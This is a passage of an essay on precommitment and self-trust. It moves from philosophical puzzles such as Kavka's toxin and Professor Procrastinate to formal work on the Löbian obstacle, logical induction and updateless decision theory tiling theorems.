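Spohn thinks a strategy should specify what to do in each decision situation the agent might later be in, where a decision situation consists of her beliefs and desires at the time. He finds the ordinary idea of a strategy too narrow. In the ordinary sense, a chess player's strategy, for example, specifies a move for each position that might arise on the board.

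Let a be her present choice under a strategy s. Let δ stand for a possible later decision situation, and s(δ) for the part of the strategy that applies there. If the only changes she expects come from acting and from learning more, the value of the strategy is

> EU(s) = Σ P(δ, given a) × EU_δ(s(δ)),

where the sum runs over all the situations δ. For each situation, she multiplies its probability by the expected utility of what the strategy prescribes there, as she would calculate it in that situation. She starts with the last choice and works backwards.

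The formula isn't suitable if she might forget things or be brainwashed, because then she shouldn't trust her later calculations. Spohn proposes that she first rank her possible later standpoints as superior, inferior or incomparable. Learning something improves her standpoint and forgetting makes it worse, while a change of taste may do neither. She should seek superior standpoints and guard against inferior ones. This explains why an ex-smoker who is afraid of becoming addicted again refuses a cigarette she might enjoy.

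By this ranking, the woman with the toxin has no reason to guard against her later self. Tomorrow afternoon she will want the same things and know everything she knows tonight, as well as whether the money has come. Unlike Ulysses, she doesn't expect anything to impair her judgement.

Spohn later developed this approach into reflexive decision theory, in which a model represents the agent's own decision situations as causes of what she does. In 2012 he argued that such a model can justify drinking the toxin, and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, to someone who accepts CDT. Roughly, her state of mind at midnight causes both the payment and the drinking, so she can compare states of mind by all their effects. A state that leads to both is worth far more than one that leads to neither. MacIntosh's objection seems to apply here too, because she could change her mind after the payment. The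 comparison favours drinking only if her state of mind at midnight settles what she does in the afternoon.

### The bootstrapping objection

If deciding to do something were itself a reason to do it, people could make any foolish act reasonable by deciding on it. Bratman called this bootstrapping. White states the principle behind the objection, which is that what a person has most reason to do at a given time can't depend on what she is willing to do then. Reasons are supposed to guide her decisions, so she can't create them just by deciding.

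The philosopher John Broome offers an explanation of why decisions matter that doesn't treat them as reasons. He compares decisions to beliefs. Suppose q obviously follows from p. Someone who believes p but not q is inconsistent, and she can fix this either by believing q or by giving up p. Her belief in p isn't a reason to believe q, since p may be false. Similarly, someone who has decided to drink the toxin now but doesn't drink it is inconsistent. She can fix this by drinking it or by dropping the decision, and consistency requires only that she do one or the other.

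"I should do it because I have decided to" has the same fault as "I believe it because I believe it". Either argument would support anything, just as Self-PA proves every statement.

The match isn't complete, however, because decisions affect the world in ways that beliefs about arithmetic don't. Nobody can make 2 + 3 equal 54 by believing it, but a person often does something because she decided to. Her decision may therefore make "I shall drink it" true, but it doesn't make drinking sensible. A decision can also create ordinary reasons to follow through, for instance if she has told her friends about it or bought a ticket. And if two routes home are equally good, she can just pick one, whereas she can't settle Goldbach's conjecture by picking an answer.

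These differences do little to show that having decided to act gives a reason to act. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that reasons such as a wish to seem steadfast, or to avoid wasting one's preparations, work much as precommitment does, by adding an incentive unrelated to the act's original merits. Picking between equal options adds no such incentive, which makes it hard to see why an earlier pick should bind someone who could just pick again.

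### How a decision can guide without adding an incentive

People nevertheless carry out most of their decisions. Someone who decides on Monday to take the early train on Friday usually takes it, without comparing timetables again that morning. Broome explains this partly by people's causal tendency to keep their intentions until they carry them out or repudiate them. Ferrero thinks this makes a decision too much like a process that runs by itself once started, and he wants to explain how the traveller can still be in rational control when she boards the train.

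His explanation is that she divides the work of deliberating between Monday and Friday. He borrows from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to leave other reasons out of account. On Friday, Monday's decision gives her a reason to take the train and also a reason not to go over the arguments again. She may rely on it under these conditions:

- She wasn't irrational or weak-willed when she made the decision.
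- She isn't in a better position to deliberate now than she was then.
- She decided on the basis of the values and concerns that she has now.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she thought the matter through again under conditions as good as Monday's.

If she learns on Thursday that the early train has no seats, she should reconsider. If she is merely tired and rushed on Friday, she has all the more reason to rely on what she worked out when she was fresh. A perfect reasoner with unlimited time wouldn't need to decide in advance, because she could think the question through again whenever she had to act.

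Precommitment is different because the penalty stays in place even if she later finds that she made a mistake, so she has to pay it or undo the arrangement. She can cancel a decision just by setting it aside, and the decision doesn't make the train any more attractive while it stands. Ferrero adds that "because I decided to" does not adequately answer someone with good grounds for questioning her choice. She should either show that she can rely on the decision or give the reasons behind it. Yudkowsky set a similar requirement for beliefs.

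The traveller is like someone working in PA+1 who learns that PA proves T and accepts T without seeing the proof. Both rely on a conclusion reached by a standard that doesn't refer to their reliance on it. The traveller's position is less secure because a proof stays valid, while her circumstances can change and she may not notice that one of the conditions no longer holds. Ferrero accepts this risk to avoid deliberating twice, but warns that somebody who never questions her decisions is bootstrapping in practice.

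His account doesn't help anyone win Kavka's prize. If the woman thought it through again in the afternoon, she would decide not to drink, unless she already accepted something like Gauthier's principle. A decision to drink therefore fails the last condition.

### Professor Procrastinate

The woman with the toxin predicts that she will do the sensible thing, but in a case Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986, an agent predicts that he won't. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write a reasonably good one.

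Philosophers called possibilists say that the professor ought to accept, because he can accept and then write the review. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted. Jackson later proposed that an agent in this position should weigh each outcome by its probability. Suppose the professor's review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0. The professor should then accept only if he has more than a 60% chance of writing his review.

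Some philosophers object to any use of such predictions. Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a prediction of the choice one is now making is irrelevant to that choice, and White agrees. Someone wondering whether to get up can't treat "I shall probably stay in bed" as a reason for or against getting up, because she can overturn the prediction by getting up. But this argument doesn't apply to the professor, because he is deciding today whether to accept and his prediction is about what he will do next month.

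Berislav Marušić objects that a person evades responsibility for something that is up to her if she predicts it when she should be deciding it. White replies that the professor can admit both that he will be fully responsible for not writing the review and that no resolution he makes today will settle whether he writes it. This reply seems right, because the professor would be evading responsibility only if he also treated the value of the review as irrelevant.

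White thinks some uses of self-prediction are excuses. His example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has been told something embarrassing by a friend. Pierre reasons that he will betray her sooner or later, so he may as well do it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. Depending on the probabilities, Jackson's method may imply that he should. To rule this out, White proposes an anti-opportunism constraint: a reason for choosing the second-best course counts only if it isn't also a reason against the best one. Impressing the crowd is a reason against keeping the secret, and loyalty already outweighs it, so Pierre can't use it. By the same test, the professor may decline so that the book gets a decent review, since writing one himself would also serve that aim, but he may not decline to keep his evenings free, because that is a reason against writing the review.

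White's constraint doesn't rule out every dubious case. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps her last packet because she will save $10 if she relapses. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so the constraint permits her to keep the packet for that reason, even though keeping it makes a relapse more likely. White considers a further rule that would discount the costs of failure when an act helps a person succeed, but he isn't sure it is needed, because throwing the packet away may already have the higher expected value.

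### Predicting that one will act well

Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) starts from cases where people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. It distinguishes the question of whether one will do something, which one answers with evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which one answers with reasons for and against. A tennis player may predict that she will lose or decide to lose. She expects to lose in both cases but reaches that view in different ways, and no amount of predicting that she will lose makes it her decision to lose.

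Hieronymi thinks a person can be certain of what she will do while she is still deciding, though many philosophers infer that she can't. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and a friend who knows her well is sure that she will. The woman trusts her friend and becomes sure too, but she hasn't yet seen for herself why she should adopt. As she comes to appreciate the reasons, her confidence in the prediction grows, and she never has to forget the prediction in order to decide.

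Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing being certain of an outcome from having no control over it. Someone whose genes give her a 30% chance of a fatal disease is uncertain whether she will get it, but if nothing she decides can change the odds, she can only plan around them. The woman considering adoption is certain of the outcome, yet it still depends on her decision. It is at least coherent to describe her as certain before she has decided, though in any real case it is hard to rule out that she has already made up her mind without noticing.

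A favourable prediction about one's own conduct can also be a good reason to take an earlier step. A whistle-blower may agree to testify partly because she is confident that she will tell the truth under pressure. Her confidence gives her a reason to take the stand, but once she is there, her reasons for telling the truth are the ordinary ones.

If that is acceptable, the professor's mistake can't be that he uses a prediction about himself. Hieronymi thinks the problem is the conflict between what he expects to do and what he thinks he should do. He can't count on his future self, which she regards as ordinary weakness of will. Ideally he would find a way to get the review written, such as making a bet that raises the stakes. If he can't, she thinks he should decline, because it would be irresponsible to accept and just resolve more firmly to write it.

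Hieronymi largely accepts White's verdict on Pierre but explains it differently. In a variation that White permits, Pierre reveals the secret now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do more harm. This Pierre also treats his weakness as a reason to act, so that can't be what the original Pierre does wrong. She thinks the original Pierre goes wrong by acting on the kind of reason that he himself considers a poor one for betraying a friend. Her explanation is simpler because it doesn't depend on his attitude towards his own flaw.

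### Willpower as team reasoning

Economists often model a person as a series of short-lived selves, each of whom gives extra weight to her own experiences. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* illustrates this with an example by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A woman must give up one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and each self counts her own evening double. In the first week she compares 6 for that night's film with 5 for the next, so she goes to the cinema and plans to write the report the following Saturday. She postpones it again in the second week, when she compares 10 with 8, and in the third, when she compares 16 with 13, so she misses the best film. If she had predicted her later choices correctly, she would have written the report in the second week. Accurate self-prediction reduces her procrastination here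 but doesn't eliminate it.

In this model, she can do better only if an earlier self changes the incentives or removes an option. Gold wants to add willpower to the model, using the theory of team reasoning that Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed for groups. A member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best combination of acts and does her part. Gold treats a person's successive selves as the team.

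Her main example is Jo, who has two days to prepare for an exam. Studying on a given day loses that day's self 3 points. The self who takes the exam gains 10 points if Jo passes, but she passes only if she studies on both days. The table shows the total points for all three selves.

| | Studies on day 2 | Rests on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Studies on day 1** | 4 | −3 |
| **Rests on day 1** | −3 | 0 |

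A self who cares only about her own day will rest. A self who identifies with Jo's whole life wants the 4 points, but on day 1 she has to consider whether her successor will study too. If the probability of that is p, studying on day 1 has an expected value of 4p − 3(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Jo therefore needs some confidence that her later self will study, but she doesn't need to precommit.

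The example depends on how selfish the selves are. If each gave her own experience only twice the weight of the others', as in the story of the films, the day 2 self would study if the day 1 self had studied, even without team reasoning, because she would value studying at 1 and resting at −3. She would rest only if she gave her own experience more than 3⅓ times the weight of the others'. So team reasoning is needed only when temptation is quite strong, which is perhaps when people speak of willpower.

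Gold also uses her model to explain how a resolution can have authority. People make resolutions because they expect to be tempted, so a later self who remembers a resolution has grounds to think it conflicts with what she now wants. If she considers only her present self, she should drop it. If she identifies with the person over time, she shares the aims of the self who made the resolution and can follow it without working everything out again. This fits Ferrero's requirement that she have decided on the basis of values she still holds. Gold leaves open how people come to identify with their later selves, but she cites psychological research in which people who felt more connected to their later selves were also more patient.

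Team reasoning gives Jo a reason to study on the second day because her whole life goes better if she does. It doesn't give the woman with the toxin the same kind of reason to drink, because once the money has arrived, drinking is worse both for her whole life and for her self that afternoon. It would favor drinking only if she assessed the plan as it stood at midnight, before the payment, as Gauthier proposes.

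## When can an agent trust its later choices instead of binding them?

Binding a later self can leave an agent worse off, even if the binding takes no money or effort, because the later self may know more. Suppose an agent must take one of two jobs. One pays $100 and the other pays nothing, and tomorrow she will find out which is which. If she commits to one today, she can expect $50, but if she waits until tomorrow to choose, she gets $100, provided she still wants the money then and reasons well.

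She therefore needs a reason to trust her later self. Trusting a later choice just because it will be her own would be Self-PA's mistake applied to choices. She might instead try to prove that her later choices will be good by a standard she accepts now. Löb's theorem makes this hard, even if her later self reasons exactly as she does.

### The Löbian obstacle

Imagine a robot at a panel of buttons, some of which are dangerous. It presses a button only if PA proves that pressing it is safe. The robot can also build a faster successor that follows the same rule, but only if PA proves that the successor will never press a dangerous button. For each button, the robot would like to reason as follows:

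1. If the successor presses this button, PA proves that pressing it is safe. This follows from the successor's code.
2. If PA proves that pressing it is safe, then pressing it is safe.
3. So if the successor presses this button, pressing it is safe.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves step 2 only for buttons that it already proves safe. The robot could look for those proofs one by one, but then it would be doing the successor's work. It can't even show from the rule that the successor will avoid a button that PA proves deadly. That would require proving that PA doesn't also prove the button safe, which amounts to proving that PA is consistent.

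Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. It also applies to an agent that builds no other agents but leaves some decisions to its later self.

A robot can get round the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. A robot that reasons in PA+1 has step 2 as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that uses PA. But that successor can't approve another one that uses PA. A robot that starts with PA+3 can have three replacements, which use PA+2, PA+1 and PA, and any later ones could use only part of PA. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about an alternative approach, calls this loss of strength undesirable. This is a serious drawback because people usually replace a machine to get one that can do more.

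The robot could also let the successor press only buttons from an approved list, or make it submit each proof for checking. Checking would work because PA can confirm any particular proof, but the robot would have to remain there to do it. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on this problem, suggested keeping one level of a learning system fixed while the level below it becomes very powerful. The fixed level would never have to approve its own replacement, but it would never improve.

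### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent may avoid the obstacle if it settles for high probability instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agent still has to describe its own probabilities without contradicting itself, and self-reference makes that difficult too. Tarski's theorem shows that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate, because one could then write a sentence that is true exactly when it is false.

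Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a partial way out. Their paper, as excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), argues that a language can nevertheless contain its own probability function. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where they worked on the result.) Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ, and let P(‘φ’) be the system's own expression for that number. Their reflection principle says:

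> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

If the system's probability for φ lies strictly between two bounds, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Its estimates of its own probabilities can therefore be accurate to any desired precision, though not always exact.

An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would run into trouble with the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%." If it were certain that it assigned exactly 30%, it would conclude that the sentence was false and lower its probability to zero, which would make the sentence true. Under the reflection principle, the agent assigns 30% but is certain only that its probability is extremely close to 30%. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is slightly below 30%, so it gives the sentence a 30% chance of being true.

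The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them or how the agent should choose. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered a sentence G that means "I assign G a probability below 10%". One act pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and another pays $5 either way. The agent assigns G a probability of 10%, so the first act should be worth $9. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the principle allows it to believe that G would probably be true if it took the other act. It can then justify the worse choice, like the five-and-ten agent.

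Another commenter had encountered similar problems and suggested that the agent should estimate each act's value without conditioning on taking that act. He expected players who reason this way to reach a Nash equilibrium, and noted that they would then defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The reflection principle can't replace precommitment because it concerns what an agent knows about its present probabilities. An agent can know these well and still expect to reason badly tomorrow. According to the post, nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent would use the result.

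### Trust in later beliefs

Logical inductors come closer to what the agent with the two jobs needs, because they have a form of trust in their own later beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A logical inductor sets new prices every day. No trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out may make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this condition.

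A logical inductor's current probability for a statement approximately equals the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. If it expected its probability to rise on balance, a trader could profit by buying now. But an agent can meet this condition without trusting her later self. Suppose she gives a statement a probability of 50% and thinks she is equally likely to become certain that it is true or that it is false. She also thinks that whichever conclusion she reaches will be wrong. Her expected later probability is still 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) draws the same distinction between this condition and trust.

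The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. Let φₙ be a statement that the inductor considers on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. The number Jₙ records whether the inductor's probability for φₙ on that later day will exceed some threshold pₙ. It is 1 if the probability will clearly exceed the threshold, 0 if it won't, and in between if the probability will be only just above it. The theorem states that

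> Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Jₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Jₙ).

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem applies to any sequence of statements that a fast program can write out. Roughly, the inductor's present probability for a statement, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above p, is at least p.

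Suppose the agent now gives a statement a probability of 20% and sees a 10% chance that it will later give the statement more than 95%. By the theorem, it should assign a probability of at least about 9.5% to the event that its confidence rises above 95% and the statement is also true. It treats its later confidence as evidence for the statement, even though it now thinks the statement is probably false.

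The in-between values of Jₙ handle paradoxical statements. Let φ be "my probability for φ on that later day will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self about φ. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require it to defer, so the theorem would be false. With a blurred threshold, the inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise that they will fail on statements like φ.

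A logical inductor that starts from PA trusts PA on the basis of experience, as Yudkowsky does. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain by day n that PA cannot prove a contradiction in fewer than f(n) symbols. But if PA is consistent, the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" never approaches 1. It also learns to recognise inconsistent theories, so it would eventually reject Self-PA.

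The inductor has no guarantee about any particular decision. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their results hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that the algorithm is impractical. The theorem is also a weak constraint on beliefs that the inductor gives almost no chance of ever holding, because both sides of the inequality are then close to zero and the permitted error may be larger than either.

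The agent with the two jobs can trust her later choice if she trusts her later beliefs and her aims stay the same. But a hitchhiker who follows CDT needs a contract even if all her later beliefs are correct, because without one she would still refuse to pay in town.

### Trust in later choices

Demski and colleagues say that an agent at one moment trusts the agent at another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. This trust is relative to a particular range of possible modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, so that the properties persist over time. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would prefer to switch to another theory.

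They look for theorems about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Like Meacham's cohesive decision theory, UDT tells an agent to do what it would have committed itself to before making any observations, based on the probabilities it had then.

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads. An agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses once the coin has landed heads, because paying then gains her nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so she would spend up to $45 on a way to bind herself to it. A UDT agent pays the $10 without binding herself.

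Dai proposed two versions. A policy π assigns an act to every possible observation, π* is the policy the agent actually follows, and u is its utility.

| Version | What the agent chooses | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.0 | An act a for its present observation o | E(u given π*(o) = a) |
| UDT 1.1 | A whole policy π | E(u given π* = π) |

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets it, and then chooses again after being told that this is its second turn. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of pressing green on its other turn, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. If it could bind itself to press green on its other turn, it would be sure of getting $10, so binding would be worth up to $6. UDT 1.1 chooses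 both responses together and presses green twice without binding.

### What the tiling theorems assume

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need only one substantive assumption, which they call Policy Fairness: two policies that produce the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. A fair problem can penalise agents for walking east, because any agent can walk another way, but not for being written in a particular programming language. For every policy that uses self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. A robot that would have rewired itself to press green can pretend to rewire itself and press green anyway. Policy Fairness makes the two policies equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

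The proof is short because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions at once and leaves nothing for a later self to work out. An agent that commits to such a policy can still use later information, since the policy already specifies how to respond to it. The agent with the two jobs, for example, could commit to taking whichever one turns out to pay. But no realistic agent can work out its response to everything in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that a theorem about trust allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its successor will do. They called this requirement the Vingean Principle.

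UDT 1.0 fits this principle better because it considers one decision at a time. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles under a condition on policies that are at least as good as the agent's own. The agent must judge each act in such a policy to be at least as good as its own act. They are dissatisfied with this result because it requires nearly assuming that the agent regards its own decisions as good.

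Their main theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. Suppose a robot can rewire itself this morning so that it will press green tonight. The theorem allows only modifications like this one, which fix a single response and can't force further modifications. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and pressing green tonight anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
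2. That combination is worth no more than the best available combination of a morning act without rewiring and an evening act.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well if it supposes only that tonight it will perform "the evening act from the best combination", without knowing which act that is.
4. The robot is certain that UDT 1.0 will select the same evening act when it considers that decision separately.
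5. The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 tonight, so it already expects what step 3 asks it to suppose. Some morning act without rewiring is therefore at least as good as rewiring.

Step 5 is only a forecast that the robot will follow a fixed standard. Step 4 excludes cases like the one with the two buttons. Step 3 is the most demanding because the robot must know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

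They present all these results as preliminary sketches. The main theorem also relies on expectations about the agent's own expectations, which would require something like Christiano's probabilistic framework, which nobody can compute with. They expect future theorems to allow more kinds of modification, but probably not all. A learning agent can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

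If the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent does not need to bind its later choices. But the theorem shows only that modifying itself is never strictly better for the agent than leaving itself alone, so the agent may be indifferent between the two.

### Information that should change a commitment

UDT guides an agent poorly if the agent's initial beliefs were poor. This is a serious problem for a logical inductor, whose early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it learns later, except where ignoring it has an advantage. They illustrate the exception with a variation on the counterfactual mugging.

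The coin now has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. In one version, the predictor considers what she would do after seeing these particular tosses. She should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11 (about 91%). In another version, her chance of getting the $100 from the predictor after tails depends on how likely she was to pay across all the practice tosses she might have seen. She should pay regardless of which tosses she saw, because her willingness to pay after one set of tosses also earns her money after others.

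So an updateless agent should respond to information when the predictor's question takes it into account. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could support this reasoning and yield a more realistic tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

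### When binding still pays

Policy Fairness fails when other people can check a person's commitment more easily than her character, as the driver can in the hitchhiker case. If the hitchhiker could verifiably alter herself so that she had to pay, that policy would be worth more than simply intending to pay, even though she would pay in town either way. The theorems would then give her no reason to rely on her intentions alone.

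Demski and colleagues also use a single utility function throughout, so their results don't cover an agent whose aims will change, such as Ulysses, who still needs to bind himself in advance.

Often an agent expects to be better informed later but isn't sure she will still want the same things. Suppose the agent with the two jobs thinks that by tomorrow she may have come to dislike money, in which case she will take the job that pays nothing. By her present standard, leaving the choice open is worth $100 if her aims stay the same and nothing if they change, while binding herself today is worth $50. She should leave it open if she is more than 50% sure that her aims will stay the same. If she had a 90% chance of guessing the right job today, binding would be worth $90, and she would need to be more than 90% sure.
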